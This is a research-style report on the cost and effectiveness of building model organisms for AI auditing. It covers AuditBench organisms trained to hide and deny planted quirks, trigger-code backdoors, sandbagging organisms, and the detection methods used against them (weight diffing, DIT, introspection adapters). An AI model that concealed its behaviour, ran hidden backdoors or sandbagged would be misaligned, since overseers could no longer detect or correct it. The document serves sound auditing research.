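There are 11,648 audits (56 organisms × 16 runs × 13 tool setups). In each one, the investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes 25,000 tokens, not counting what its tools return. This output costs about $1,460 in total. Input costs more because the agent rereads the whole conversation at every step. Each audit has 60 steps, with an average of 30,000 tokens to reread per step, for a total of 1.8 million input tokens. The table assumes that the provider charges a tenth of the usual price for repeated input. Without that discount, the agent would cost about $22,400 instead of $4,190.

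| Item | Quantity | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing transcripts | 84,000 | 4.5 cents each | $3,780 |
| Writing documents | 560,000 | 0.525 cents each | $2,940 |
| Writing concealment data | 14,000 conversations | 10 cents each | $1,400 |
| Training | 84 adapters | 139 H100-hours in total | $560 |
| Checking for the quirk and for admissions | 5,600 conversations | 5 cents each | $280 |
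| Preparing Petri transcripts | 17,808 conversations | 10 cents each | $1,780 |
| Running the agent | 11,648 audits | 36 cents each | $4,190 |
| Running the organisms during audits | 11,648 audits | 123 GPU-seconds each | $1,600 |
| Total | | | $16,530 |

The training figure is based on 3 million tokens for each concealment adapter. Petri is an open-source tool that holds test conversations with a model from a list of starting scenarios. Sheshadri and colleagues used it to run 106 scenarios three times on every organism and let the agent read the 50 most suspicious results. The table's figure for the organisms' own computing is based on an organism reading 200,000 tokens and writing 20,000 per audit, with four GPUs together writing 1,500 tokens per second. The table leaves out salaries, failed attempts and the settings the researchers tried before the final runs.

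Generated data makes up about half of the total, and the audits make up almost all the rest. Moving the suite to a 14-billion-parameter base model would cut the cost of training to about $110 and the cost of running the organisms to about $320. That would save around $1,700, or 10% of the total, and leave the cost of the data and the agent unchanged.

Other changes would save more. At Thinking Machines Lab's rates for GPT-OSS-120B, writing a transcript set would cost about $20 instead of $270, and using that model for the documents too would save $5,800 across the suite. A builder would have to test whether its transcripts plant the quirks as effectively. Running each audit 4 times instead of 16 would save $4,300, but would raise the sampling error of the average for one tool setup over all 56 organisms from roughly 2 percentage points to 3.

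The training cost estimate assumes that the GPUs stay busy. A service that charges by the token could plausibly charge $11 per million tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model, which would bring the cost of training the suite to about $7,900. Under that pricing, a smaller base model would save much more.

### A bug in half the organisms

Checking has a low cost in the table, but missing a fault can be expensive. After training the first version of the suite, Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for behavior they hadn't planted. In 2,240 of them (20.3%), the organism finished its answer and then made up a reply from the user. All but 5 of those transcripts came from organisms trained with KTO.

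The cause was in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the KTO examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. All of these faulty examples were marked as good. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected organisms and repeated every experiment in the paper. In a test on the worst-affected organism, the share of answers with an invented user message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

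By the estimates above, retraining 28 concealment adapters costs about $65, and repeating the audits costs about $7,600. Reading a few hundred sampled answers per organism before the first audit would probably have exposed a fault this common. An agent in training could also have learned to exploit the fault, since an invented user message identifies an organism as a KTO model regardless of its quirk.

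The researchers then checked three retrained organisms for other damage. On four instruction-following tests, these kept an average of 95.4% of the base model's performance. They also sometimes made up facts about themselves, such as PRISM-4's parameter count, and wandered off topic. Keeping this much performance is a good result for training in two stages with separate adapters, which can make forgetting worse, but three organisms are a small sample of 56.

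### Success depends on how the organism was trained

At the end of an audit, the agent submits ten guesses, and a judge model counts the audit as a success if any of them matches the planted quirk. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone.

Averaged over the tool setups, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest organisms, which learned their quirks from documents and had supervised concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits on the hardest, which learned from transcripts and had KTO. Both groups have the same quirks and base model, so the training method alone more than halved the success rate.

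The recipe also changes which tools are useful. One tool has a helper model write 20 or 100 openings of ordinary text, with no chat formatting, and returns the organism's continuations. It raised overall success to 58.0%, the best of any tool. On document organisms, success reached 86.6% after supervised concealment training and 82.6% after KTO, as expected, because those organisms were trained to continue plain text. On transcript organisms, the gains were modest and mostly disappeared after KTO.

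White-box tools show a similar split. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document organisms with supervised concealment training. They lowered it on KTO organisms, by 3.5 percentage points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on transcripts. In the hardest group, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than conversation alone, and the best of the 12 raised success by only 2.1 points.

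A tool can do harm by misleading the agent. Steering an organism toward honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent followed those false leads. The success rate with this tool was 22.3%. Agents also ignored useful tools. In two thirds of the runs where they could use plain text completion without the helper model, they never did.

Testing a tool without an agent is cheaper but less reliable, because an agent may not use the evidence the tool finds. To avoid paying for agent runs while designing tools, Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool on fixed prompts and asked a judge whether the output contained evidence of the quirk. For an organism that cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the test cases, one white-box tool did find evidence, in the form of features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents kept asking generic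 coding questions and missed the quirk.

Some of the agent's successes come from traces of the training data. The default agent rarely identified Contextual Optimism, the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers. Adding a tool that has the organism write the user's messages raised success to 15 of 16 runs on the document version and 14 of 16 on the transcript version, both with supervised concealment training. The organism kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on this. A model that had come to favor its developer's staff by accident might not invent such users.

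Training an agent on these organisms would reward it for whatever works on the recipe used to make them. An agent trained only on document organisms would learn to use text completion every time. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools across several training methods, since nobody knows which one best matches the difficulty of auditing future models. The same advice applies to training data for agents.

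### Why 56 organisms are not 56 independent cases

Four versions of one quirk share the same behavior and often the same obstacles to discovering it. The default agent found the Animal Welfare quirk in 60 of 64 runs, so it succeeded in at least 12 of the 16 runs on every version. It found Defer-To-Users, in which the model agrees with users who are wrong, in 17 of 64.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much such overlap matters. If *N* organisms come in groups of *m* versions, and results within a group have correlation ρ, they carry about as much information about the average as

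*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent organisms. For AuditBench, *N* is 56 and *m* is 4. With no correlation the answer is 56, with a correlation of 0.5 it is about 22, and with perfect correlation it is 14. Repeating each audit 16 times makes the result for each organism more precise but adds no new quirks. The four versions are useful for a different purpose, which is comparing recipes while the quirk stays the same.

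The 14 quirks aren't fully independent of tool design, because Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 organisms with six of the quirks to develop and adjust their tools. The overall averages include those six quirks as well as the eight that played no part in that work. All 56 organisms also share one base model, one fictional persona and training data from the same few Claude models.

Fourteen hidden behaviors are far too few for training an agent. An agent that had memorized the list could submit the same ten descriptions after every audit, without asking a question, and be right 71% of the time, well above the 58.0% that the best tool achieved. AuditBench works better as a test for agents trained on other organisms. Researchers have since used it that way for introspection adapters, which they trained on hundreds of organisms.

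### The smaller Qwen versions

Sheshadri and colleagues also planted the quirks in a smaller Qwen 3 model, which is Qwen 3 14B in the current paper but Qwen3-32B in the March blog post. The project's Hugging Face page lists adapters for the 32-billion-parameter model, and another Hugging Face page has one for the 14-billion-parameter model, so both sets exist at least in part. One of the 32-billion-parameter organisms has a quirk called research sandbagging, which isn't among the paper's 14, so that set may belong to an earlier version of the suite. The paper's measurements are for the 14-billion-parameter set.

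Those organisms were trained on the same data by the same method, and they show their quirks and rarely admit to them. The method therefore works on a model one fifth the size, at least by those two measures. Training and checking 56 of them would cost only about $400 at the prices assumed above, because the data already existed.

However, the paper's audit results all come from the Llama organisms, so a builder choosing between the two sizes can't tell from them whether the same tools would succeed on the same quirks in the smaller model. Auditing the Qwen set with all 13 setups would cost roughly $6,300. It would also take some preparation, because the feature-labeling tool relies on a component that another company trained for Llama 3.3 70B.

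### Recovering quirks from the weights

If an auditor has both the organism and its base model, subtracting one set of weights from the other gives exactly what the training changed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses this difference to undo the concealment training. For each matrix, singular value decomposition splits the change into directions, strongest first:

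Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Here *v* is an input direction, *u* the matching output direction and σ the strength. The method is to keep only the first term for every matrix, add it to the base model and ask the resulting model about itself.

*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a forum write-up of the work, explains the idea behind this. In one of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen organisms, most of the changes to the weight matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. Stable rank is the sum of all the σ² divided by the largest σ², so strengths of 3, 1 and 1 give 11/9, or about 1.2. One direction therefore accounted for most of the change in a typical matrix. The researchers guessed that the strongest direction holds the quirk and the weaker ones hold the concealment.

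Each shortened organism answered 15 generic questions, and GPT-5 made ten guesses at its quirk from the answers. This found the quirk in 85–98% of cases for document organisms and 18–38% for transcript organisms, using only those 15 answers instead of a long investigation. The comparison with AuditBench's other tools isn't quite even, because the agent using them was Claude Haiku 4.5, and some of the advantage may come from GPT-5 being a better guesser.

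The method may work in large part because each AuditBench organism is the sum of a quirk adapter and a concealment adapter. A quirk adapter trained on 40,000 documents receives 5,000 updates, while a concealment adapter trained on around 2,000 conversations would receive about 250. The strongest direction in the sum therefore probably comes from the quirk adapter, and keeping only that direction would remove most of the concealment. A quirk adapter trained on transcripts receives 750 updates, so it may be closer in size to the concealment adapter and harder to separate from it.

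The write-up offers another explanation for the gap, that transcript organisms never learned to describe their quirk, so removing the concealment can't reveal a description. Both explanations could be true. Hugging Face also hosts quirk adapters from before the concealment stage, so anyone could check the first explanation without training anything, by comparing those adapters' strongest directions with those of the finished organisms.

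A test on a different organism suggests the method depends on the organism having a single quirk. The researchers applied it to an adapter that had learned to exploit 52 supposed flaws in reward models. Keeping one direction per matrix revealed none of the flaws, and keeping two or three directions revealed three of them. That adapter's changes had a much higher stable rank than AuditBench's.

However, the ICML paper reports that a method that doesn't inspect the weights works equally well. It compares the organism's next-word probabilities with those of a reference model and exaggerates the differences, so that the organism produces words it would normally suppress. The reference doesn't have to be the base model. Document organisms therefore seem easy to expose by more than one method, and the geometry of adapters can't fully explain why.

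Results from other weight comparisons are mixed. *Watch the Weights* (2025) used directions from weight differences to detect hidden triggers in five models trained by reinforcement learning, and detection was perfect in all five. Using the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model gave perfect detection in only two. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) applied the same kind of analysis to adapters to tell harmful fine-tuning from harmless. It scored between 0.57 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The main directions of change therefore don't reliably reveal what a model learned, even among adapters.

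Planting the same behavior through an adapter and through full fine-tuning makes it possible to separate the effects of the adapter from those of the behavior. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) includes such a pair, in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to comply with harmful requests on a secret trigger. AuditBench has no such pair, and the write-up on weight truncation leaves open whether truncation works beyond adapters. Fully fine-tuning one document organism for each of the 14 quirks on existing data would take about $540 of GPU time and 2 TB of storage.

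## Diff Interpretation Tuning, thousands of rank-1 adapters

AuditBench's 14 quirks are far too few to train an auditor. To train one, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made more than 40,000 organisms in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, at an average of less than a cent of GPU time each. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), uses the organisms to train one extra adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its training changed it. The adapter learned to name hidden topics reliably, even in organisms with much larger adapters than those in its training set, but it was useless on a second kind of organism.

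### How the method works

DIT has three steps:

1. Choose many labels, such as "Harry Potter", and generate a small dataset for each one in which the assistant behaves accordingly.
2. Fine-tune the base model separately on each dataset. This produces a set of organisms with known labels.
3. Attach one further adapter, the DIT adapter, to each organism in turn. Train it so that the combined model answers a question such as "What topic have you been trained on?" with that organism's label. The base model and the organism's own adapter stay frozen.

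An auditor can then attach the DIT adapter to an organism from outside the training set and ask the same question.

Let *M*ᵢ be the *i*-th of *n* organisms, *q*ᵢ the question, *y*ᵢ the correct answer and *A* the DIT adapter, and let *M*ᵢ ⊕ *A* be the organism with the DIT adapter attached. Training minimizes

*L*(*A*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ(*M*ᵢ ⊕ *A*, *q*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

where the loss on a single answer is

ℓ(*M*, *q*, *y*) = −Σₜ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *q*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁).

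Here *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the answer, and *P* is the probability the model gives it after the question and the earlier tokens. The loss is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Because *A* is the same for every organism, it can't store the answers itself and has to bring out something that differs between organisms.

This makes DIT a white-box tool rather than an investigator agent. It answers in one reply, but it works only with the base model its organisms were built on. A DIT adapter trained on cheap 1-billion-parameter organisms does not fit a 70-billion-parameter model, so a builder needs a new suite of organisms for every base model.

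### Topics hidden behind a code

The first suite has 4,760 organisms, each of which brings up a different topic, but only when the user's message begins with a secret code. One organism refers to the NBA whenever a message opens with "Your SEP code is 432" followed by any three more digits. When asked whether language models are smart, it compares them to star basketball players. With a different code or none, it gives an ordinary answer.

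Goel and colleagues got the topics by having ChatGPT list 100 categories and GPT-4o mini suggest about 100 topics in each. They removed duplicates and sampled from the remaining 7,930, which range from Lady Gaga to Ricardian equivalence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the 270 questions used for every topic. GPT-4o mini was instructed to answer them as a big fan of the topic and to work in references to it.

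Each organism is a rank-1 adapter on all the linear layers. When the correct code is present, training uses the ordinary supervised loss on the fan's answer. When the code is wrong or missing, the loss is the KL divergence between the organism's next-token probabilities and the base model's, which penalizes any change in behavior. Examples with no code get five times the weight of the others. Each organism trains on the 270 questions with a learning rate of 10⁻³.

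Goel and colleagues trained the DIT adapter, which has rank 16, on 4,660 of these organisms and tested it on the other 100. A judge model rated how close each guess was to the true topic, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). For example, the guess "Jazz Education" scored 3 when the true topic was "Jazz Documentaries". On Qwen3-4B, DIT averaged 4.76. A model that guessed from the organism's answers to 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38. When Goel and colleagues put the code in front of every question, that model averaged 4.73, about the same as DIT scored without the code.

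They also gave the organism and its base model to an investigator agent running on GPT-5.1, with up to 20 messages. The agent did worse than the 20 fixed questions. Those questions came from the same question bank as the training data, so they may have set off the quirk by accident more often. On Qwen3-4B, allowing 100 messages hardly helped. Agents that knew the code improved quickly.

That makes the suite a poor choice for training an agent that works through conversation, because the agent would almost never discover the quirk and so would almost never earn a reward to learn from. Training one would require triggers that it could plausibly encounter by chance, such as the mention of an employer that sets off Contextual Optimism.

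### News stories without their headline

The second suite has 8,860 organisms, each trained on 100 short news stories about one invented event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver. GPT-4o mini wrote the stories from a headline, under instructions to spread the headline's content over several sentences and never restate it in one. The organisms are rank-8 adapters and have no trigger. The DIT adapter has to answer with the headline, which appears nowhere in the training data.

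After training on 8,760 of the organisms, DIT scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. A baseline that asks the organism for a news story and has another model summarize it scored 3.65 and 4.11. This baseline is much stronger than the 20-question one in the topic suite, because nothing is hidden in these organisms.

### Cents per organism

Training thousands of tiny adapters one at a time would leave the GPU mostly idle. Goel and colleagues trained 8 or 16 together on one H100 by splitting the calculation the way a server running many adapters does. The table gives the training time per topic organism and its cost at their assumed price of $2 per H100-hour. The cost doubles at the $4 used for AuditBench above.

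| Base model | GPU time per organism | Cost per organism | DIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 10.7 seconds | 0.59 cents | 4.14 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.7 seconds | 0.82 cents | 4.29 |
| Gemma3-4B | 28.2 seconds | 1.57 cents | 4.82 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.1 seconds | 1.62 cents | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.3 seconds | 2.35 cents | 4.71 |

A news organism takes less than 4 seconds to train and costs about 0.2 cents, because it uses fewer examples and a simpler loss. The researchers built the topic suite on all five base models and the news suite on two. Together, the suites contain 41,520 organisms and cost about $365 in GPU time.

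Generating the data cost more than training on it, as it did for AuditBench. The news stories came to around 200 million tokens and cost about $120, or 1.4 cents per headline, more than six times the cost of training on them once. Goel and colleagues give no figure for the topic data. If an answer averages 200 tokens, the topic data would cost about 3 cents per topic and $150 for the suite at the same price per token. Because they could reuse each dataset on several base models, data and training together cost roughly 1.5 cents per organism. By the estimates in the AuditBench section, data and training for one of its organisms cost about $155, or ten thousand times as much.

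The adapters also take up little storage. A rank-1 adapter on Qwen3-4B has about 2 million parameters, so all 4,760 take up around 20 GB, while as many full copies of the model would take up 38 TB.

A DIT adapter works with only one base model, so the cost on large models matters. If cost scales in proportion to model size, a topic organism on a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about 28 cents in GPU time, and 4,660 of them would cost about $1,300. Most research groups could afford that, though they would also need several GPUs to hold the model.

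In the table, the two smallest models score about half a point lower than the others, and going from 4 billion to 8 billion parameters brings no improvement. Some of the gap may come from how the DIT adapter was trained or graded. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) repeated the experiment in *WaXup* on Gemma 3 1B, with ten separately trained DIT adapters and a different judge model, and got an average of 4.73.

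### How many organisms it takes

Goel and colleagues also trained DIT adapters on smaller samples of the topic suite, using Qwen3-4B. The costs below cover only the GPU time for the organisms.

| Training organisms | Average score | Guesses that scored 5 | Cost of training them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.19 | 1% | $0.06 |
| 18 | 1.60 | 7% | $0.29 |
| 72 | 3.24 | 44% | $1.17 |
| 291 | 4.17 | 69% | $4.71 |
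| 1,165 | 4.73 | 89% | $18.87 |
| 2,330 | 4.55 | 80% | $37.75 |
| 4,660 | 4.78 | 88% | $75.49 |

With fewer than ten organisms, the adapter did no better than asking the organism directly, which scores 1.21. The score rises steeply between 36 organisms (2.32) and 72 (3.24), and a suite the size of AuditBench would fall in that range. Beyond about 1,200 organisms, adding more improves the score little. The dip at 2,330 is probably noise, since a difference of 0.2 points is not unusual with 100 test organisms.

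Training on more organisms also helped with unfamiliar triggers. Goel and colleagues made test organisms triggered by a zero-width space, an invisible character, instead of a code. Scores on these rose steadily with the number of training organisms, though the number of training steps stayed the same. The full DIT adapter scored 4.66 when the character came at the start of the message and 4.58 when it came at a random position, so it had learned something more general than how to imitate the phrase "Your SEP code is".

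### From rank-1 adapters to full fine-tuning

The most useful experiment for anyone hoping to save money with cheap organisms tests the DIT adapter on expensive ones. Goel and colleagues trained new versions of the 100 test organisms with higher-rank adapters and with full fine-tuning, then applied the DIT adapter that had trained only on rank-1 organisms. The table also shows how well a guesser did after someone gave the organism its code and asked what topic it was trained on.

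| Test organisms | Qwen3-4B, DIT | Qwen3-4B, asked with the code | Gemma3-4B, DIT | Gemma3-4B, asked with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 4.76 | 3.28 | 4.82 | 4.09 |
| Rank 8 | 4.67 | 3.61 | 4.88 | 4.10 |
| Rank 64 | 4.79 | 3.62 | 4.88 | 3.93 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.75 | 1.88 | 4.58 | 3.26 |

Raising the adapter rank from 1 to 64 made no difference. Switching to full fine-tuning lowered Gemma's average score by a quarter of a point and Qwen's by two points. For Qwen, 31% of guesses scored 5 and 43% scored 1, so DIT usually either recognized the topic or missed it completely.

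The Qwen result may be due as much to the test organisms as to DIT. Even with the code, the fully fine-tuned Qwen organisms revealed their topic much less often when asked directly. They did have the quirk, because asking 20 questions with the code still gave a score of 4.53. But those questions resembled the training data, and the quirk seems to have spread less to questions that didn't, including the one DIT uses. Goel and colleagues trained all the fully fine-tuned organisms at a single learning rate, 10⁻⁵, and a higher one might have produced a stronger quirk and a better DIT score. They also found that raising the DIT adapter's rank above 16 didn't help, so a lack of capacity in the adapter isn't the explanation.

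Boëlle and colleagues call the original method fragile when the organisms change. On their version of the topic suite, however, scores fell only slightly, from 4.73 on rank-1 organisms to between 4.57 and 4.64 on higher ranks.

They found more reason for concern about rank 1 on a harder suite of 987 ordinary language tasks, such as translating from Gujarati to Marathi. They trained organisms on these tasks and had the DIT adapter name each organism's task. The adapter scored about 3.9 when trained on rank-1 organisms and about 4.6 when trained on rank-64 organisms, which also made it better at describing rank-1 test organisms (4.53 compared with 3.95). Rank-16 organisms did as well as rank-64 ones and need only about 4% more arithmetic than rank 1 on a model this small, so rank 1 saves little except storage. However, all ranks used the same learning rate, so the rank-1 organisms may have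 learned their tasks less well. The training set also included organisms trained on different examples of the test tasks, so the scores don't measure how well DIT describes a new task.

### Two kinds of organism, no shared skill

Each DIT adapter failed on the suite it wasn't trained on. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 4.76 on hidden topics and 1.25 on news headlines, and the news adapter scored 4.22 on headlines and 1.22 on topics. The pattern was the same on Gemma3-4B, where the mismatched pairs scored 1.08 and 1.16. An unmodified organism scores between 1.00 and 1.21 when asked directly, so training on thousands of organisms of one kind barely helped an adapter with the other. Answer format doesn't explain this, because Goel and colleagues had another model convert topics to headlines, or headlines to topics, before grading.

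DIT couldn't recover the triggers either. Goel and colleagues trained new DIT adapters on the topic suite to answer with the three-digit code instead of the topic, and on all five base models they got 0 of 100 test codes right. There are only 1,000 possible codes, so each would have appeared in the training set four or five times, and random guessing would get an average of 0.5 right across the 500 tests. The researchers suspect that naming the code is much harder in principle than naming the topic, because the model has to work backward from a circuit that recognizes the code rather than just produce some version of the behavior. They compare this to finding the input that produces a given cryptographic hash. This is a serious gap for an audit, because a report that a model sometimes gives biased feedback is much less useful if it doesn't identify who receives that feedback.

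A comment on Goel and colleagues' (2025) forum post, also titled *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, suggests why the skill is so narrow. The commenter guessed that the adapter triggers the quirk and then makes the model name whatever concept comes up, and one of the researchers replied with a similar intuition. If that is right, the topic adapter learned a trick that works for any organism with one dominant concept, but it would not help with an event spread over 100 stories or a code that the organism recognizes but never writes.

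How the organism learned its behavior may also matter. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of training on about 11,000 adapters to recover instruction documents. The method recovered 39–44% of the key instructions from adapters that had stored the document, but only 1–2% from adapters trained on behavior that followed it. The second kind may contain less of the text, but it is the kind that transcript distillation produces.

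### Paying for variety

The topic suite has thousands of topics but only one kind of quirk, one trigger format and one set of questions. It therefore provides 4,660 examples for predicting success on a new topic, but only one for predicting success on a new kind of quirk. Going from 1,165 organisms to 4,660 cost about $57 in GPU time, plus perhaps $110 for data, and raised the score by 0.05. That is a small sum, but the same effort spent on a few dozen other kinds of quirk would probably have been more useful for training the adapter. Goel and colleagues also attribute the failure to training sets that were too small and too uniform, though they didn't test that explanation. Testing it would take at least three suites, because a builder who trains on two needs a third to measure transfer.

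Cheap ways of making more organisms don't solve this. Boëlle and colleagues average the weights of two organisms to make a third that has both behaviors, which requires no training. This raised scores on their language tasks from about 4.6 to almost 4.9. But they point out that averaging can only recombine existing behaviors, not add new ones.

Later projects used more varied adapters. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) say their method transferred much more broadly because they used larger models, more varied organisms and an added round of DPO, with model size mattering most. *LoRAcles* (2026) gets variety without invented quirks by training each adapter on a few documents from ordinary pretraining text. The researchers then train a model to read the adapter's weights and answer questions about those documents. Performance rose smoothly as the number of adapters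 increased to 100,000, and the method had some success at naming triggers defined by meaning instead of by a code. However, it often reports things that aren't there and picks up only the most prominent changes in a model.

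## Introspection adapters, hundreds of organisms used to train one auditor

Diff Interpretation Tuning produced adapters that could name an unfamiliar topic but failed on an unfamiliar kind of quirk. Shenoy and colleagues kept the basic method but trained on far more varied organisms, mostly using a 70-billion-parameter base model. They call the result an introspection adapter. It could describe quirks in organisms that other researchers had made by quite different methods, but it also reported many quirks that the organisms didn't have.

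### Teaching one adapter to report many quirks

As in Diff Interpretation Tuning, the organisms stay frozen while one more adapter is trained across all of them. Here the adapter is trained so that each organism answers general questions about itself by describing its quirk in the first person. For example, an organism that sabotages spelling corrections should answer that it adds errors when asked to fix spelling. Each organism comes with 100 such questions and answers.

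This supervised stage rewards the correct description but doesn't penalize any particular wrong one, and the trained adapter tends to fall back on quirks from its training set. Shenoy and colleagues therefore add a DPO stage:

1. Before supervised training starts, they set aside 10% of the organisms.
2. Afterward, they attach the adapter to those organisms and sample answers.
3. A judge model scores each answer from 1 to 10 for how well it matches the true quirk.
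4. They pair answers that scored at least 7 with answers that scored at least 2 points lower. The pool also includes the true description, which counts as a 10, and descriptions of unrelated quirks, which count as 1.
5. They train the adapter to prefer the better answer in each pair.

For a better answer *y*⁺ and a worse answer *y*⁻ to the same question, the standard DPO loss is

ℓ = −log σ(β [log (*P*(*y*⁺) / *P*₀(*y*⁺)) − log (*P*(*y*⁻) / *P*₀(*y*⁻))])

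where *P* is the probability that the model with the adapter now gives an answer, and *P*₀ is the probability it gave before DPO began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the adapter may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

Setting organisms aside matters because the adapter soon memorizes the ones it trains on. Boëlle and colleagues ran the supervised stage on 520 organisms that Shenoy and colleagues had released for Qwen3-14B. The adapter had memorized them after about 300 steps, having seen each one roughly 18 times. It would make few mistakes on a memorized organism, and DPO needs those mistakes as bad examples.

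To isolate the effect of DPO, Shenoy and colleagues trained two adapters, one with a DPO stage and one without, on the same number of Llama organisms from seven categories. The adapter with DPO reported quirks more accurately on both held-out organisms and AuditBench, with a larger gain on AuditBench. A builder can therefore get better reports by adding DPO, without making more organisms.

### 682 organisms in eight categories

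The suite has eight categories, including one for sandbaggers, models that deliberately underperform. The "Quirks" category contains only odd habits that need no trigger, although elsewhere the word covers any planted behavior.

| Category | Organisms | Example | Training samples per organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context | 2,000–2,500 |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when fixing spelling | 2,500–3,000 |
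| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times | 10,000 |
| Heuristic following | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home | 450–1,000 |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Downplays fire risks | — |
| Benign roleplay | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert | — |
| Obscured malign | 56 | Builds unhealthy dependence, with harmless quirks as distractors | 517–8,000 |
| Sandbaggers | 28 | Answers math questions correctly only with a password | — |

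Shenoy and colleagues give no sample counts for the roleplay and sandbagging categories. They trained their main adapter without the sandbagging and obscured malign categories, which leaves 598 organisms.

For most categories, the data came from a model instructed to behave in the chosen way, and a judge model discarded answers that didn't show the behavior. In the rare-quirk data, only 6–15% of the samples show the quirk and the rest are normal chat.

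They also tried to remove clues that would let the adapter name a quirk without recognizing the behavior. If a heuristic organism's training answers stated the rule "pick the cheapest", the adapter could learn to repeat those words, so another model rewrote the answers to leave the rule out. Each backdoor organism also trained on 1,000 ordinary answers to prompts with the wrong trigger. Half of these prompts used triggers from ten other organisms.

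These organisms were much cheaper to make than AuditBench's. If a backdoor organism trains twice on 2,750 samples of 500 tokens each, training the 70-billion-parameter model takes 32 minutes of H100 time and costs about $2, on the earlier assumptions about GPU speed and price. Having the base model write the samples would add roughly $3, and having a cheap commercial model check them would add another $3. At $8 each, all 682 organisms would cost about $5,500. AuditBench's data and training cost about $155 per organism, partly because a more expensive model wrote long transcripts and every organism went through concealment training.

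Training the introspection adapter costs far less than making the organisms. If a question and its answer take 100 tokens, one supervised pass over the 598 organisms costs about $5. Shenoy and colleagues list the high upfront cost as a limitation of their method, and by this estimate the organisms account for almost all of it. Once the adapter is trained, sampling 100 short answers from a new organism costs a few cents.

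### Larger models gave better reports

To test the effect of model size, Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters, using the same five categories and only the supervised stage. On held-out organisms from those categories, the verbalization rate rose from 37.7% for the smallest model to 77.3% for the largest. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size, so differences in baseline verbalization alone don't explain the increase.

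By contrast, scores in the earlier topic experiments stopped improving at 4 billion parameters, but they were already close to the maximum. Describing backdoors and harmful roles is harder and left more room for improvement.

The organism and the auditor are the same model in the size experiment, so it can't show whether larger organisms provide better training material or larger models are better at describing themselves. If the gain comes from the auditor, a separate, capable investigator agent might learn just as much from small organisms, and its builder could avoid paying for 23 times as much computation per token.

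The experiment also tested only categories the adapters were trained on. There is some indirect evidence that model size helps with unfamiliar organisms too. In other experiments that used only the supervised stage, the verbalization rate on AuditBench was about 10% with Qwen3-14B and roughly 25% to 40% with Llama 70B. However, the base models come from different families, and the training categories weren't identical.

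### Variety helped, but benign organisms lowered the score

Shenoy and colleagues tested the effect of training variety on Qwen3-14B by training adapters on one, three, five or seven categories. For each number below seven, they trained seven adapters on different combinations of categories and averaged the results. On held-out organisms, the verbalization rate rose from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, it rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then leveled off.

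The AuditBench figures are better evidence of transfer than the improvement from adding training categories. If the held-out organisms came from the same mix of categories in every test, an adapter trained on more categories would be tested on fewer unfamiliar ones, so its score could rise even if it had learned nothing more general. Adding categories presumably also added organisms, so some of the improvement could come from the larger number of organisms.

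The choice of categories also matters. Shenoy and colleagues trained eight adapters on Llama 70B with the supervised stage only, leaving out a different category each time. Verbalization on AuditBench averaged 25.6% when the training set included benign roleplay and 40.5% when it didn't. They suspect that training on so many helpful organisms made the adapters less likely to report harmful behavior. However, only one adapter left out benign roleplay, so the 40.5% presumably comes from a single training run, and the researchers warn that single runs vary considerably.

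That reluctance might be useful in a real audit. All of AuditBench's quirks are concerning, and the verbalization rate counts only correct descriptions, so an adapter that tends to report something alarming has an advantage on this test. The benign organisms may also have reduced false alarms about harmless models, but the comparison didn't measure this. Shenoy and colleagues kept the benign organisms in their main adapter.

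The benign category could also account for part of the leveling off on Qwen. The seven-category adapter had to include it, while some of the five-category adapters would have left it out. Repeating the experiment without benign organisms would show whether variety stops helping at five categories.

### Fewer organisms were enough, and some could be faulty

In another experiment on Llama 70B, Shenoy and colleagues kept all eight categories but used fewer organisms in each, again without DPO. With 40% of the organisms, or about 270, the adapter kept all of its AuditBench performance and most of its performance on held-out organisms. At $8 each, those organisms would cost about $2,200 instead of $5,500. The researchers suggest that future suites might use many more categories with fewer organisms in each.

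On Qwen3-14B, they also cut the number of questions and answers per organism from 100 to 12, which lowered the verbalization rate by only about 6%, averaged over held-out organisms and a version of AuditBench. They cut the data that trains the introspection adapter, which costs only a few dollars, and not the data that plants the quirks, so the result doesn't mean that researchers could plant a quirk with an eighth as many samples.

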